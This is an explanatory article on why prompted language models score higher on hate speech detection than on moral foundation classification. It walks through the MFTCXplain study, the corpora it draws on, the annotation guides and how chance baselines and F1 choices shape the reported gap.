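# Why language models score higher at detecting hate speech than at classifying moral violations

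## The two labelling tasks and how they are scored

Hate speech detection means deciding whether a text abuses people, or incites others against them, because of the group they belong to. Moral sentiment classification means deciding which moral values a text expresses, such as concern about harm or fairness. Online platforms need hate speech detection because they receive more posts than moderators can read. Social scientists have used moral sentiment classification to study topics such as violent protest and charitable giving (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman et al., *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*).

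In both tasks, people label a set of texts, and researchers compare a computer's labels with the human ones, which serve as the standard and are called reference labels. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt both tasks from written instructions alone. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models on both tasks, found much higher scores for hate speech than for moral values, and interpreted the difference as a sign of weak moral reasoning. Whether that interpretation holds depends largely on what the annotators had to decide in each task and how the scores are calculated.

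### What a hate-speech annotator decides

The annotator reads a text and answers yes or no to whether it is hate speech. For most of their tweets, Trager and colleagues used a definition from a 2012 study of comments on news sites by Karmen Erjavec and Melita Poler Kovačič. An expression qualifies if it insults, intimidates, harasses or otherwise abuses people, or if it incites violence, hatred or discrimination. In either case, it must target people for a characteristic such as race, religion, gender, disability or political conviction. The list ends with "and so forth", so annotators may include other characteristics.

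Hate speech differs from ordinary abuse in its link to a group. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, give the example "They should lock you up!" They would not count this threat as hate speech even if the person addressed belongs to a minority, because nothing in the words connects the threat with the minority. They would count it if the sentence also included a slur for that minority.

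Beyond this core, definitions vary. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions, mostly from research papers, with others from platform policies, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. Almost all the definitions specified a form of communication, a target and some problematic content, and nearly all tied the attack to an attribute of the target. Only some mentioned that hate can be implicit, as in irony or a stereotype. Only some referred to consequences for society or the victim, or made exceptions, for instance for attacks on a person's opinions.

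Several of the differences can change whether a text is labelled hate speech. Khurana and colleagues point out that Belgian criminal law protects groups defined by language, while Dutch law does not. They also ask whether members of a dominant group can be victims at all, or only when the speaker calls for violence against them. The speaker's identity may matter too, since using a slur for one's own group in order to reclaim it is different from an outsider using the same word. Annotators can seldom apply that distinction because they usually see only the text.

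What counts as hate speech also depends on the law. Bateni (2026), in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, contrasts European Union legislation, which concentrates on public incitement to violence or hatred, with the broader dictionary sense of abusive or threatening language that expresses prejudice. Denying a genocide may count as hate speech in several European countries, but the First Amendment generally protects it in the United States.

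Research teams also differ in how much freedom they give annotators. Prescriptive instructions require everyone to apply the same detailed criteria, while descriptive instructions let annotators use their own sense of the term, because the researchers also want to record where they disagree. Khurana and colleagues argue that datasets for training yes-or-no classifiers should normally be prescriptive, but that many of them define hate speech loosely enough to let in unintended subjectivity. The yes-or-no question therefore makes hate speech look more settled than it is, and a model's score on one dataset may not hold on another.

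### Moral Foundations Theory

The moral task takes its labels from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph formulated in 2004 to explain why similar moral themes recur in different cultures. The theory is descriptive, so it covers what people treat as right and wrong but not whether they are correct. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the four claims the theory rests on: some moral foundations are innate, culture then shapes them, people usually reach moral judgements quickly and by intuition, and there are several moral principles, which can conflict. On its own terms, the theory fails if any one of these claims is false.

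The original version has five foundations, each with a virtue as its positive pole and a vice as its negative pole. In the table below, the evolutionary problems follow the survey by Zangari and colleagues, and the anchor words are some of those that Hoover and colleagues gave their annotators.

| Foundation | Virtue / vice label | Proposed evolutionary problem | Anchor words (virtue / vice) |
|---|---|---|---|
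| Care | care / harm | protecting children | protect, compassion / kill, suffer |
| Fairness | fairness / cheating | gaining from two-way partnerships | equal, justice / unjust, dishonest |
| Loyalty | loyalty / betrayal | holding coalitions together | solidarity, family / betray, abandon |
| Authority | authority / subversion | getting on within hierarchies | duty, law / chaos, disorder |
| Purity | purity / degradation | avoiding infectious disease | sacred, pure / dirty, disgusting |

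Some authors write "sanctity" for purity. Later work has proposed further foundations, such as liberty, with oppression as its vice.

Hoover and colleagues label the two poles of each foundation separately because people express them in different ways. For example, "We must end suffering" concerns harm, while a call for kindness and compassion concerns care, and a text can contain either without the other. This gives ten moral labels, and a text can have several of them. An eleventh label, "nonmoral", is for texts with no moral content.

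The vice labels describe what a text is about. "Harm" means that a tweet is about harm as a moral wrong, which its author may well be condemning. It does not mean that the tweet is harmful or its author cruel. Likewise, "moral violation" here means a wrong that a text describes or condemns.

### From the theory to a label

In the original coding guide, which Hoover and colleagues print as an appendix, the annotator first decides whether the text has any moral content. If it does, the annotator picks the best-fitting foundation and then adds any others that apply. Anchor words help, but they aren't enough to decide the label. For example, someone who threatens to "murder" a dog because it is too cute uses an anchor word for harm but isn't expressing anything about harm.

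A message that calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible" is harder to label. It is plainly a moral statement, but which foundation it belongs to may depend on who wrote it, which the annotator does not know. A secular liberal might be complaining about women's rights, and so about fairness, while a conservative Christian might be complaining about abortion itself, and perhaps about purity. Hoover and colleagues therefore trained their annotators to rely mainly on explicit signals in the text and to infer the author's intention only when they could strongly defend the inference. They also warned against reading too literally, and against training annotators until they agree, since in their view moral labels have no objective criterion, only degrees of consensus.

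Trager and colleagues adapted this guide for their own dataset and changed its emphasis. Their annotators had to decide whether the author of a text was communicating a moral attitude, emotion or judgement, even if the text contained no moral words. The guide's example is a sports fan who stays with the team at "10-0 or 0-10", which expresses loyalty without using the word. The change was based on an earlier study that compared people's Facebook updates with their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. People who used more explicitly moral words tended to show stronger concern for care, fairness and purity, but not for loyalty or authority. A method that relies on moral vocabulary will therefore miss some of what people care about. But annotators must infer more when they look beyond explicit moral words, so even careful readers can more easily disagree.

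Trager and colleagues print an English tweet that reads, "No one should suffer just because they're different." In the hate speech task, the answer is no, because the tweet abuses nobody and defends people who are targets of abuse. In the moral sentiment task, the reference label is harm, because the writer condemns suffering.

The first answer is hard to dispute. The second is reasonable, but other labels are plausible too. The sentence could be expressing care, because it asks for people to be safe from suffering, or objecting to unfair treatment, because the suffering comes "just because they're different". A reader who answered "care" would have understood the tweet but would not have matched the reference label.

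A second tweet from the same set reads "Yes do hurt your selves gun control freaks." It is also labelled harm, but here the writer is wishing harm on people, and the hate-speech answer is yes. So neither label can be inferred from the other. The hate-speech answer also depends on the definition used. Erjavec and Kovačič include political conviction among the characteristics that define a group, so their definition covers supporters of gun control. Under a definition limited to race, religion, gender and similar attributes, the tweet would only be offensive.

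### Three English corpora

Much of the research on moral sentiment in English uses three collections of labelled text. The first is the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Hoover and colleagues published in 2020. It has 35,108 tweets in seven sets. Six cover All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. Other researchers had gathered the seventh to study hate speech and offensive language. Thirteen trained undergraduates labelled the tweets, and at least three of them read each one. Ten of the thirteen placed themselves on the liberal side of politics.

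Moral content is rare on Twitter, even on these topics, so the team used a program to score tweets by how close their wording came to each virtue and vice, rather than relying on random sampling. For each topic, they took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten labels, plus 500 with scores near zero. Most labels were still uncommon. In the hate-speech set, 4,452 of 4,961 tweets were labelled nonmoral and only six were labelled purity. In the Black Lives Matter set, 1,037 of 5,257 were labelled harm. These counts use a majority rule, which accepts a label if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it.

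The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus followed in 2022. It contains 16,123 comments on politics and everyday moral questions from 12 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. At least three trained annotators labelled each comment using eight categories from a revised version of the theory, so the labels do not match those of the Twitter corpus one for one.

The third collection consists of news text. It was used to build the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, a word list for measuring moral language whose makers wanted to draw on ordinary readers' intuitions rather than experts' choices. Skorski and Landowska (2025) report in *Beyond Human Judgment* that the collection contains 54,867 segments from about 8,000 news documents, by outlets that include the Washington Post, CNN and Fox News. A group of 654 crowd workers made 73,001 annotations, an average of about 1.3 per segment, far fewer than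 the three or more for each tweet or Reddit comment. The data record only the foundations that a worker found, so we can't be sure whether an unlabelled segment lacks moral content or has moral content that went unmarked.

Published counts for these corpora sometimes differ, so studies that name the same corpus may be using somewhat different versions of it. Skorski and Landowska give 33,686 tweets and 23 annotators for the Twitter corpus, and 17,885 comments for the Reddit one.

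### Precision, recall and the scores built on them

Suppose a model has to find the tweets about harm in a set of 200, of which 20 have harm as their reference label. The counts below are invented.

| | Reference label: harm | Reference label: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers: harm | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Model answers: no harm | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The model agrees with the reference label on 174 of the 200 tweets, so its plain accuracy is 0.87. This is high mainly because most of the tweets are not about harm. The other measures give more detail about where the errors fall.

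*Precision* is the share of the model's "harm" answers that are correct: 12 / 30 = 0.40.

*Recall* is the share of the true harm tweets that the model finds: 12 / 20 = 0.60.

*F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that falls closer to the lower of the two: 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48.

*Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes. If "no harm" is treated as a class, its F1 is about 0.93, and averaging that with the 0.48 for "harm" gives a macro-F1 of about 0.70. When a study averages over ten moral labels, a rare label such as purity counts as much as a common one such as harm.

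*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of true cases found with the share of false cases rejected. The model rejects 162 of the 180 tweets that are not about harm, which is 0.90, so its balanced accuracy is (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75.

The same set of answers gives an F1 for harm of 0.48, a macro-F1 of 0.70 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. All three are correct, but F1 for harm ignores the 162 correct rejections, while the other two count them. Anyone comparing two studies needs to check first which score each reports.

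*Kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and researchers use it mostly to compare annotators with one another. If the rows and columns of the table were two annotators, they would agree on 0.87 of the tweets. Given how often each answers "harm", they would agree on 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78 of them by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.87 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.41. Fleiss's kappa extends this to more than two annotators.

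Kappa tends to be low when a label is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. Hoover and colleagues therefore also report a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). With two possible answers, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one, which is 0.74 here. Annotators who look mediocre by kappa can look fairly consistent by PABAK.

### Ways of putting the question to a model

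Researchers can label text automatically in two main ways. They can use a trained classifier, which is a model, usually a small one, whose parameters have been fitted to labelled examples of the task. Or they can use a prompted model, which is a large language model that is given written instructions while its parameters stay unchanged. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only the instructions and the text to be labelled. In few-shot prompting, the instructions also include a handful of texts with their correct labels. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model must work through the problem step by step before answering.

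## The 2025 study that reported the gap

Trager and colleagues tried all three kinds of prompt on a dataset they built for the purpose, MFTCXplain, short for Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus with Explanations. They posted the study as a preprint in June 2025 and published it that November in Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to the proceedings of a large conference on language processing. The dataset's main strength is that both tasks use the same tweets, so a difference between a model's two scores can't arise because one set of texts was harder to read than the other.

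### Where the tweets came from

The dataset has 704 tweets in English, 621 in Italian, 608 in Persian and 1,067 in Brazilian Portuguese. Trager and colleagues count 1,453 of them as hate speech and 1,547 as not, a far more even balance than a random sample of Twitter would have. Most of the tweets came from older hate-speech datasets. Because those datasets used different definitions of hate speech, the team relabelled the English and Persian tweets under the 2012 definition by Erjavec and Kovačič, which the Italian datasets already followed.

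For English, the team took 572 tweets from a collection of offensive language, choosing only those that earlier annotators had marked as offensive and aimed at a group. The other 132 came from a dataset on the 2020 US election and already had a hate-speech label. The team reread all 704 and found that only 310 met the stricter definition. Since the other 394 had also once been considered offensive or hateful, a model can't separate the two classes just by looking for rude words. The earlier labels must have been noisy, though, because the English examples not labeled as hate speech include "No one should suffer just because they're different."

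The Italian part combines 150 tweets from a dataset on politics, 150 from one on immigration, and 321 from a collection, mostly about politics, that had no hate-speech labels until the team added them. Of these tweets, 300 are hateful and 321 are not. Those totals match the sizes of the sources exactly, so all the hateful tweets may have come from the first two datasets and all the rest from the third, though Trager and colleagues don't describe such a split. If there was one, a model could have told the classes apart partly by topic or style, which might help explain why the study's highest hate-speech scores are for the Italian tweets.

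The Persian tweets began as a sample of 500 hateful and 500 other tweets from an existing dataset, and about 600 remained after relabelling. The Portuguese tweets date from 24 April 2020, when Brazil's justice minister, Sérgio Moro, resigned from Jair Bolsonaro's government. The team collected 6,000 tweets during the announcement and drew about 1,000 of them at random, roughly half with "hate speech or offensive language" and half without.

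A specialist in hate speech labelled the Portuguese tweets under a different scheme from the one used for the other languages. One of the worked examples in the Portuguese prompt is an obscene insult to Bolsonaro that mentions no group, yet it is labelled as hate speech. The hate-speech question in Portuguese is therefore closer to asking whether a tweet is abusive, and the scores aren't quite comparable with those for the other languages.

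### Moral labels, rationales and annotators

Annotators gave each tweet with moral content one to three of the ten moral labels, ranked from most to least prominent. For each label, they also marked a rationale, the shortest stretch of words that conveyed the moral sentiment.

One English tweet complains that nowadays you "just make an allegation" and a life is over, and ends with "Liberals are mentally ill!" The annotator labelled it as hate speech and gave it the moral labels cheating, which fits the complaint about the law, and degradation, which fits the insult.

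Some labels are much more common than others. Tweets about harm make up 24% of the words in the corpus and tweets about cheating 18%, while those about purity make up only 1%. In English, harm accounts for 41%.

Five graduate students with a mean age of 29 did the moral labelling after lectures, readings and a good deal of practice. Two labelled the Portuguese tweets, and each of the other languages had one annotator. For 1,933 of the 3,000 tweets, the reference label is therefore one person's judgement, and nobody can calculate how often a second annotator would have agreed. The team discussed difficult cases with the annotators throughout the work, which can correct misreadings of the guide but doesn't measure agreement.

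Trager and colleagues could calculate kappa for Portuguese. It was between 0.61 and 0.80 for seven categories, including care, harm and fairness, and above 0.80 for the other four, which were loyalty, subversion, degradation and nonmoral. These figures are high for such a subjective task, but the two annotators had discussed their disagreements, and the team reports that this raised the scores. The figures therefore show how far two trained people can agree after a discussion, a step that is not available to a model.

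The annotators said it was hard to tell vice from virtue within a foundation, especially in tweets that depend on cultural knowledge. Under the study's scoring, a model that picks the right foundation but confuses vice with virtue gets no credit.

The team also recorded the annotators' politics, religion, personality and income. As a group, the annotators leaned liberal and came from households richer than their national averages. There were too few of them to separate the effect of any one trait from individual habits.

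### What the models had to do

Trager and colleagues describe the task as three "hops", a term from research on questions that need several linked inferences. The model decides whether the tweet is hate speech, names the moral value in it, and gives the words that justify that choice of value. The idea is that a good explanation of hate speech should connect the abuse with the moral principle the tweet's author appeals to.

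The hops are less closely linked than the name suggests. The moral question applies to every tweet, hateful or not, and each answer gets its own score, so a model can fail the first hop and pass the second. The second hop, labeled "moral violations" in the study's captions, also covers virtues.

The team tested two models. One was Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model whose parameters can be downloaded. The team describes the other in the set-up as GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model chosen for its balance of performance and cost, but labels it in the results table as GPT-4o, a larger and more capable model. GPT-4o mini is probably correct, because the team gives a reason for choosing it. Both models date from 2024, so the results describe that generation.

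The team used prompts in the same language as the tweets. It had tried English prompts for every language, but the GPT model then refused far more often to respond to non-English tweets.

The zero-shot prompt described each moral foundation in a sentence, listed the ten labels and specified the answer format. It didn't define hate speech, which the annotators took to include abuse based on political conviction. A model that didn't include such abuse would therefore lose points on attacks on "liberals" or "gun control freaks".

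The prompt also left out the annotators' convention for vice labels. In their guide, a virtue label means roughly that something good should happen, and a vice label that something bad should not. In the prompt, care "involves concern for the well-being of others", while its vices involve "harm, cruelty, or indifference to suffering". Someone who had read only the prompt would probably label "No one should suffer just because they're different" as care, but under the guide's convention it fits the vice label. A model can therefore follow the prompt sensibly and still miss the reference label on such a tweet.

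The few-shot prompt added four tweets with their answers, which can illustrate at most four of the ten labels. The Italian tweets, for instance, cover fairness, subversion, cheating and loyalty. The chain-of-thought prompt split the work into numbered steps, but its list of options omitted care in every language except Persian. Because it also allowed only the final answers as output, the model could not write out its reasoning first, which makes the prompt a weak test of whether step-by-step reasoning helps.

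Every prompt asked for the most prominent moral value. The team counted an answer as correct if it matched any of the labels the annotator had chosen, even the third. This rule favours the models, so their low scores on moral values don't come from having to reproduce the full list.

### The scores

The table gives the F1 for hate speech, followed by the F1 for moral values, in each of the 24 conditions.

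| Model and prompt | English | Italian | Persian | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero-shot | 0.739 / 0.324 | 0.836 / 0.340 | 0.695 / 0.326 | 0.642 / 0.264 |
| Llama, four examples | 0.636 / 0.301 | 0.787 / 0.378 | 0.658 / 0.335 | 0.751 / 0.264 |
| Llama, chain-of-thought | 0.659 / 0.322 | 0.791 / 0.357 | 0.658 / 0.347 | 0.697 / 0.309 |
| GPT, zero-shot | 0.738 / 0.254 | 0.826 / 0.384 | 0.642 / 0.231 | 0.624 / 0.265 |
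| GPT, four examples | 0.635 / 0.225 | 0.680 / 0.390 | 0.744 / 0.275 | 0.760 / 0.317 |
| GPT, chain-of-thought | 0.698 / 0.202 | 0.825 / 0.440 | 0.668 / 0.183 | 0.609 / 0.232 |

The hate-speech score is higher than the moral score in all 24 combinations of two models, four languages and three prompts. The hate-speech score ranges from 0.609 to 0.836 and averages 0.71, while the moral score ranges from 0.183 to 0.440 and averages 0.30. The difference ranges from 0.29 to 0.50. Such a consistent gap is unlikely to be an accident of one condition, though all 24 share the same labels and scoring method.

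Five of the moral scores are above the 0.35 limit given in the preprint's abstract. All five are in Italian, and the highest is 0.440, from the GPT model with the chain-of-thought prompt. The often-quoted 0.836 for hate speech is the highest score on that task, where only ten of the 24 scores are above 0.7. Comparing 0.836 with 0.35 therefore sets the best result on one task against something close to a typical result on the other. The difference between the averages is a fairer measure of the gap, and it is still large, at about 0.4.

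Neither examples nor chain-of-thought prompting helped consistently. With four examples, both models got better at detecting hate speech in Portuguese (by 0.11 for Llama and 0.14 for the GPT model) and worse in English and Italian. The Portuguese gain may have come from the examples showing that ordinary insults counted as hate speech. The chain-of-thought prompt raised Llama's moral score slightly in three languages, but lowered the GPT model's in three and raised it only in Italian.

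The two scores also did not always change together. The smallest gap in the study occurred when the GPT model received four Italian examples, because its hate-speech score fell from 0.826 to 0.680 while its moral score barely changed.

### The words the models gave as reasons

The third hop compares the words a model cites with the words the annotator marked. The basic measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words the two sets share by the number of distinct words across both. If an annotator marks "mentally ill" and a model cites "Liberals are mentally ill", they share two of four distinct words, so the similarity is 0.5.

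Trager and colleagues calculated this in three ways: the plain version, one that keeps only the best match among the annotator's rationales, and one that averages the overlap in both directions, from the model's words to the annotator's and back. They also used BERTScore, which compares texts by the numerical representations a language model assigns to their words, so a paraphrase can score well without repeating any of the original words.

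Plain Jaccard scores ranged from 0.099 to 0.414. Best-match scores ranged from 0.232 to 0.565, and the highest was Llama's in Portuguese. The two Portuguese annotators' own rationales overlapped by 0.551 to 0.632, so Llama's best-match score fell within the range of human agreement, although a best match is easier to achieve than an ordinary one.

The models look worse on BERTScore. The Portuguese annotators scored about 0.9 with each other, while the models' plain scores in that language were between 0.198 and 0.361. Researchers can calculate BERTScore with or without a rescaling step that lowers the numbers considerably, so this comparison holds only if the team calculated both sets of scores the same way.

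Long answers also count against the models. The annotators had to mark the shortest stretch of text that carried the moral sentiment, but the English prompt asked for a brief justification that highlighted the relevant words. A model that answered in a full sentence would overlap less with the annotation even if it had found the right phrase. Only the Italian prompt asked for the exact words, and Italian had the highest plain Jaccard score in five of the six combinations of model and prompt.

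The team observed that the models wrote longer rationales than the annotators marked and sometimes added explanations despite instructions not to. The first observation is plausible, but the reported figures don't establish it. The lengths given for the annotators' rationales, from 13.7 words in Portuguese to 16.9 in Persian, are identical to the average sentence lengths in the tweets, so they don't appear to be the lengths of the rationales.

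A low overlap can therefore mean that a model selected the wrong part of the tweet, or that it selected the right part but included more words. Rationale scores would be better evidence about moral reasoning if the team had reported them separately for tweets the model labeled correctly.

### Hate speech and vice labels

Trager and colleagues also looked at which moral labels the annotators had given to hateful tweets. Very few were labelled nonmoral. Most had vice labels, most often harm and degradation, and hateful tweets were much more likely to be labelled harm than care, or degradation than purity. A minority appealed to virtues, for example by presenting hostility to outsiders as loyalty to one's own group.

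Hateful tweets usually had a vice label, but so did many tweets that were not hateful. In English and Persian, cheating was more common in non-hateful tweets than in hateful ones. Knowing that a tweet is hateful therefore narrows the likely moral labels to the five vices but doesn't show which one applies, so skill at detecting hate speech gives a model only limited help in classifying moral violations.

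Earlier work had connected hatred with moral language. Kennedy, Golazizian and colleagues (2023), in *The (moral) language of hate*, argued that people who express hatred often believe they are in the right, and looked for traces of this in three kinds of text. They began with English translations of Nazi propaganda: 264 speeches and articles, and *Mein Kampf*. They used lists of group names to find sentences that referred to Jews or to Germans, then measured how close each sentence's vocabulary was to a list of words for each moral foundation. Trained coders also labelled 1,000 passages by hand to check the method, and their labels correlated significantly with its results.

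The second study examined slurs in 25 languages, and the third covered about 5.9 million posts on Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Moral language was associated with hateful language in all three studies. Purity was a prominent moral concern in the propaganda and on Gab, and loyalty was prominent in the slurs.

These results support the general claim that hate speech tends to be moralised. They give weaker support to the claim that it relies on vices more than virtues, because in the propaganda study Kennedy and colleagues merged each foundation's vice and virtue words into one list. Their article opens with a call by Osama bin Laden for "purifying and cleansing the Arabian Peninsula" of unbelievers, which uses the language of purity, a virtue, for a hateful purpose. One annotator might label such a sentence purity and another degradation.

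*Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* reports that each additional moral word in posts by politicians, journalists and activists was associated with roughly 11 to 16% higher odds of hate speech in a reply. The study is observational, so the association may arise only because moral words are more common on topics that attract hatred.

Part of the association in MFTCXplain may also come from how the annotators used the vice labels. Under their guide, they should label a tweet "harm" when it condemns harm, but they also gave that label to the tweet that wishes harm on "gun control freaks". If abuse can get a vice label, hateful tweets will tend to have one whether or not the writer is making a moral argument. A model then has to infer which of the two uses of "harm" the annotator had in mind.

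### The authors' explanation and its rivals

Trager and colleagues think the gap arises because moral reasoning requires "contextual and culturally situated interpretation" as well as a surface understanding of the text. They conclude that current models have a limited ability to absorb and reflect how people reason about morality. The limitations they list include the small group of annotators, the choice of only four languages, the small range of models, and the assumptions built into Moral Foundations Theory.

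The explanation contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that moral labelling is harder than hate-speech detection, which is consistent with the scores. The second is that the models fail because they reason poorly about morality. To assess this, it would help to know how well a person would do with the same short prompt, one answer per tweet and the same scoring. The preprint reports kappa for the Portuguese annotators but no such human score.

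Several other explanations fit the same results. A yes-or-no question on a balanced set is much easier to guess correctly than a choice among ten labels and "none". Rare labels can also lower the average score on moral violations.

Surface cues could raise the hate speech detection score. If slurs and insults are enough to identify most hateful tweets, a model can score high with little understanding. The gap should then shrink on hate speech that avoids such words.

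The models may also identify what a tweet condemns but, being unfamiliar with the labels, call it "care" where these annotators use "harm". Training on labelled examples would teach them the convention. Trager and colleagues' overview of earlier moral datasets lists F-scores between 0.72 and 0.82 for trained classifiers, far above any of the prompted models' scores, though those classifiers were tested on other English texts and scored with other methods. The Brazilian dataset in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) allows a closer comparison because it also has both hate speech and moral labels.

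If people disagree more about moral labels than about hate speech, no model could score equally well on both, however well it reasoned. MFTCXplain can't show whether they do in three of its languages, because those had a single annotator.

Part of the study's explanation is cultural. A model trained mostly on English text might miss what a Persian or Brazilian writer means by an appeal to honour or God. But the moral scores in English are low too, and with the GPT model they are below the Portuguese ones under every prompt, so unfamiliarity with other cultures can't be the whole explanation. *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a Persian benchmark of 1,200 texts with seven steps, allows a closer look at one culture.

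Weak moral reasoning may still explain some of the gap. If it does, the same models should do badly when they have to judge a situation and defend their judgement in their own words, without fitting the answer into ten fixed categories.

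## How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The models averaged 0.71 on hate speech and 0.30 on moral values. This difference overstates how much better they understood hate speech, because guessing would score much higher on the first task than on the second. Trager and colleagues don't report what guessing would score on either task, but the make-up of their dataset is enough to work it out.

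### What guessing earns

A model that labels each of the 3,000 tweets by coin toss finds about half of the 1,453 hateful ones. About 48% of its "hate speech" answers are right, because 48% of the tweets are hateful. A model that always answers "hate speech" has the same precision of 0.48 and finds every hateful tweet, but it identifies no harmless ones. The scores of these two strategies depend on which F1 the researcher calculates.

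| Strategy | F1 on the hateful class alone | Macro-F1 over both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Always answer "hate speech" | 0.65 | 0.33 |

Trager and colleagues mention macro F1 when describing their set-up, but use the term "standard F1" for hate speech in their evaluation section. They probably mean macro F1 in both places, since "standard" seems to contrast with the "adapted" F1 they used for moral values. If they scored only the hateful class, the results look much weaker. Always answering "hate speech" would then score between 0.61 in English and 0.68 in Portuguese, based on each language's counts. Six of the 24 hate-speech scores, three in Persian and three in Portuguese, are below that baseline for their language.

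Scoring lower than a model that always predicts yes wouldn't prove that a model had learned nothing, because F1 on a single class favors models that predict yes too often. A model with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.53 gets an F1 of 0.64, yet it can plainly tell hateful tweets from others.

There are eleven possible answers for moral values, the ten labels and "None". If all eleven were equally common and each tweet had one label, random guessing would have a precision and recall of 1/11 for every class, giving a macro-F1 of about 0.09. The study accepts a match with any of a tweet's labels, which raises the figure to about 0.18 for tweets with two labels and 0.27 for tweets with three. Unequal class frequencies lower the figure. A uniform guess has an F1 of about 0.13 on a label that applies to 24% of tweets and only 0.02 on one that applies to 1%.

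### Putting both scores on one scale

A simple correction sets guessing at zero and a perfect score at one:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa has the same form. The table applies the formula to four of the study's conditions, using a chance level of 0.50 for hate speech and 0.09 for moral values.

| Condition | Hate speech, raw / rescaled | Moral values, raw / rescaled |
|---|---|---|
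| Llama, zero-shot, Italian | 0.836 / 0.67 | 0.340 / 0.27 |
| Llama, zero-shot, English | 0.739 / 0.48 | 0.324 / 0.26 |
| Llama, zero-shot, Portuguese | 0.642 / 0.28 | 0.264 / 0.19 |
| GPT, four examples, Italian | 0.680 / 0.36 | 0.390 / 0.33 |

The gap in the Italian zero-shot result remains wide, at 0.40. In Portuguese, with the same model and type of prompt, the gap falls from 0.38 in the raw scores to 0.09. Averaged over all 24 conditions, it shrinks from about 0.41 to about 0.18, a drop of a little over half.

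This is an illustration, not a measurement. The formula suits accuracy, where "the share of tweets a guesser would have got right" has a clear meaning, but an average of F1 over eleven unequal classes has no single chance level. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible on both tasks, which is doubtful wherever careful annotators would disagree.

Trager and colleagues could fairly reply that hate speech still scores higher in all 24 conditions after rescaling, and by more than 0.25 in ten of them. The correction may also overstate the moral scores, since it ignores the extra credit for second and third labels. If every tweet had two labels, chance would be 0.18, the average rescaled moral score would drop from 0.23 to 0.15, and the gap would grow back to about 0.27.

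The reply depends on reading the hate-speech score as a macro-F1, however. If the score covers only the hateful class, and zero is set at what a model would earn by always answering yes, the average rescaled hate-speech score is about 0.16. That is lower than the 0.23 for moral values and roughly level with the 0.15. This baseline is harsh, for the reason given above, but a model with no understanding could reach it. On an eleven-class macro-F1, by contrast, a constant answer can earn at most 0.09.

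### Rare labels

Macro-F1 weighs every class equally, so a few rare labels can lower the moral score sharply. Suppose a model labels 40% of the tweets in each class correctly and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other ten options. Its F1 is 0.50 on a label with 24% of the tweets, like harm, but 0.11 on a label with 1%, like purity, even though it recognises both equally often. The purity score is lower because most of the tweets the model labels as purity belong to other classes. This doesn't happen in the hate-speech task, because its two classes are almost equal in size.

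Other ways of averaging create other problems. Micro-F1 pools the answers for all classes before scoring them, and weighted F1 averages the classes' scores in proportion to class size. Hinojosa-Lee, Braet and Springael (2024), in *Performance Metrics for Multilabel Emotion Classification*, compared both with macro-F1 on emotion labels of unequal frequency, using word lists built from two datasets. They found that micro-F1 overestimates performance and macro-F1 penalises the common classes. Weighted F1 was the most balanced, but they advise reporting all three.

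Harm accounts for 41% of the English material, measured in words. If its share of tweets is similar, a program that always answers "harm" would get a micro-F1 of about 0.41 and a macro-F1 of about 0.05. The two models scored between 0.202 and 0.324 across the English prompts. They therefore did much better than this program if the reported moral scores are macro averages, and worse if they are micro averages. Trager and colleagues explain when an answer counts as correct, but not how they averaged the adapted score over the labels.

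### One answer against three, and near misses

Under an ordinary multi-label score, a model allowed to name only one value can't get full marks on a tweet labeled with several. If a tweet has three labels and the model correctly names one, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, giving an F1 of 0.50. The study's adapted score removes most of this penalty.

But a near miss, such as answering "fairness" when the correct label is "cheating", still earns no credit. Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic F1 Scores* that subjective labels should not be scored this way. Jackson Trager is also the first author of the MFTCXplain study.

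Semantic F1, an alternative to ordinary F1, uses a table that gives every pair of labels a similarity between 0 and 1. Semantic precision matches each of the model's labels to the most similar reference label and averages the similarities. Semantic recall does the same for each reference label, matching it to the most similar of the model's labels. Semantic F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For example, a model might label a tweet fairness when the reference labels are cheating and harm. If fairness has a similarity of 0.8 to cheating and 0.3 to harm, semantic precision is 0.8, semantic recall is (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55, and semantic F1 is 0.65, whereas ordinary F1 would be zero. If every label has a similarity of 0 to all the others, semantic F1 equals ordinary F1.

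In a simulation, Chochlakis and colleagues arranged 24 labels in a circle and replaced correct labels with wrong ones at different distances. Ordinary F1 barely changed with distance, while semantic F1 fell steadily as it increased. They also used models to detect emotions in dialogues where one person tries to persuade another to give to charity, then used those emotions to predict who would succeed. Models' semantic F1 scores on a separate emotion dataset better indicated how useful their labels would be for this prediction than their ordinary F1 scores did.

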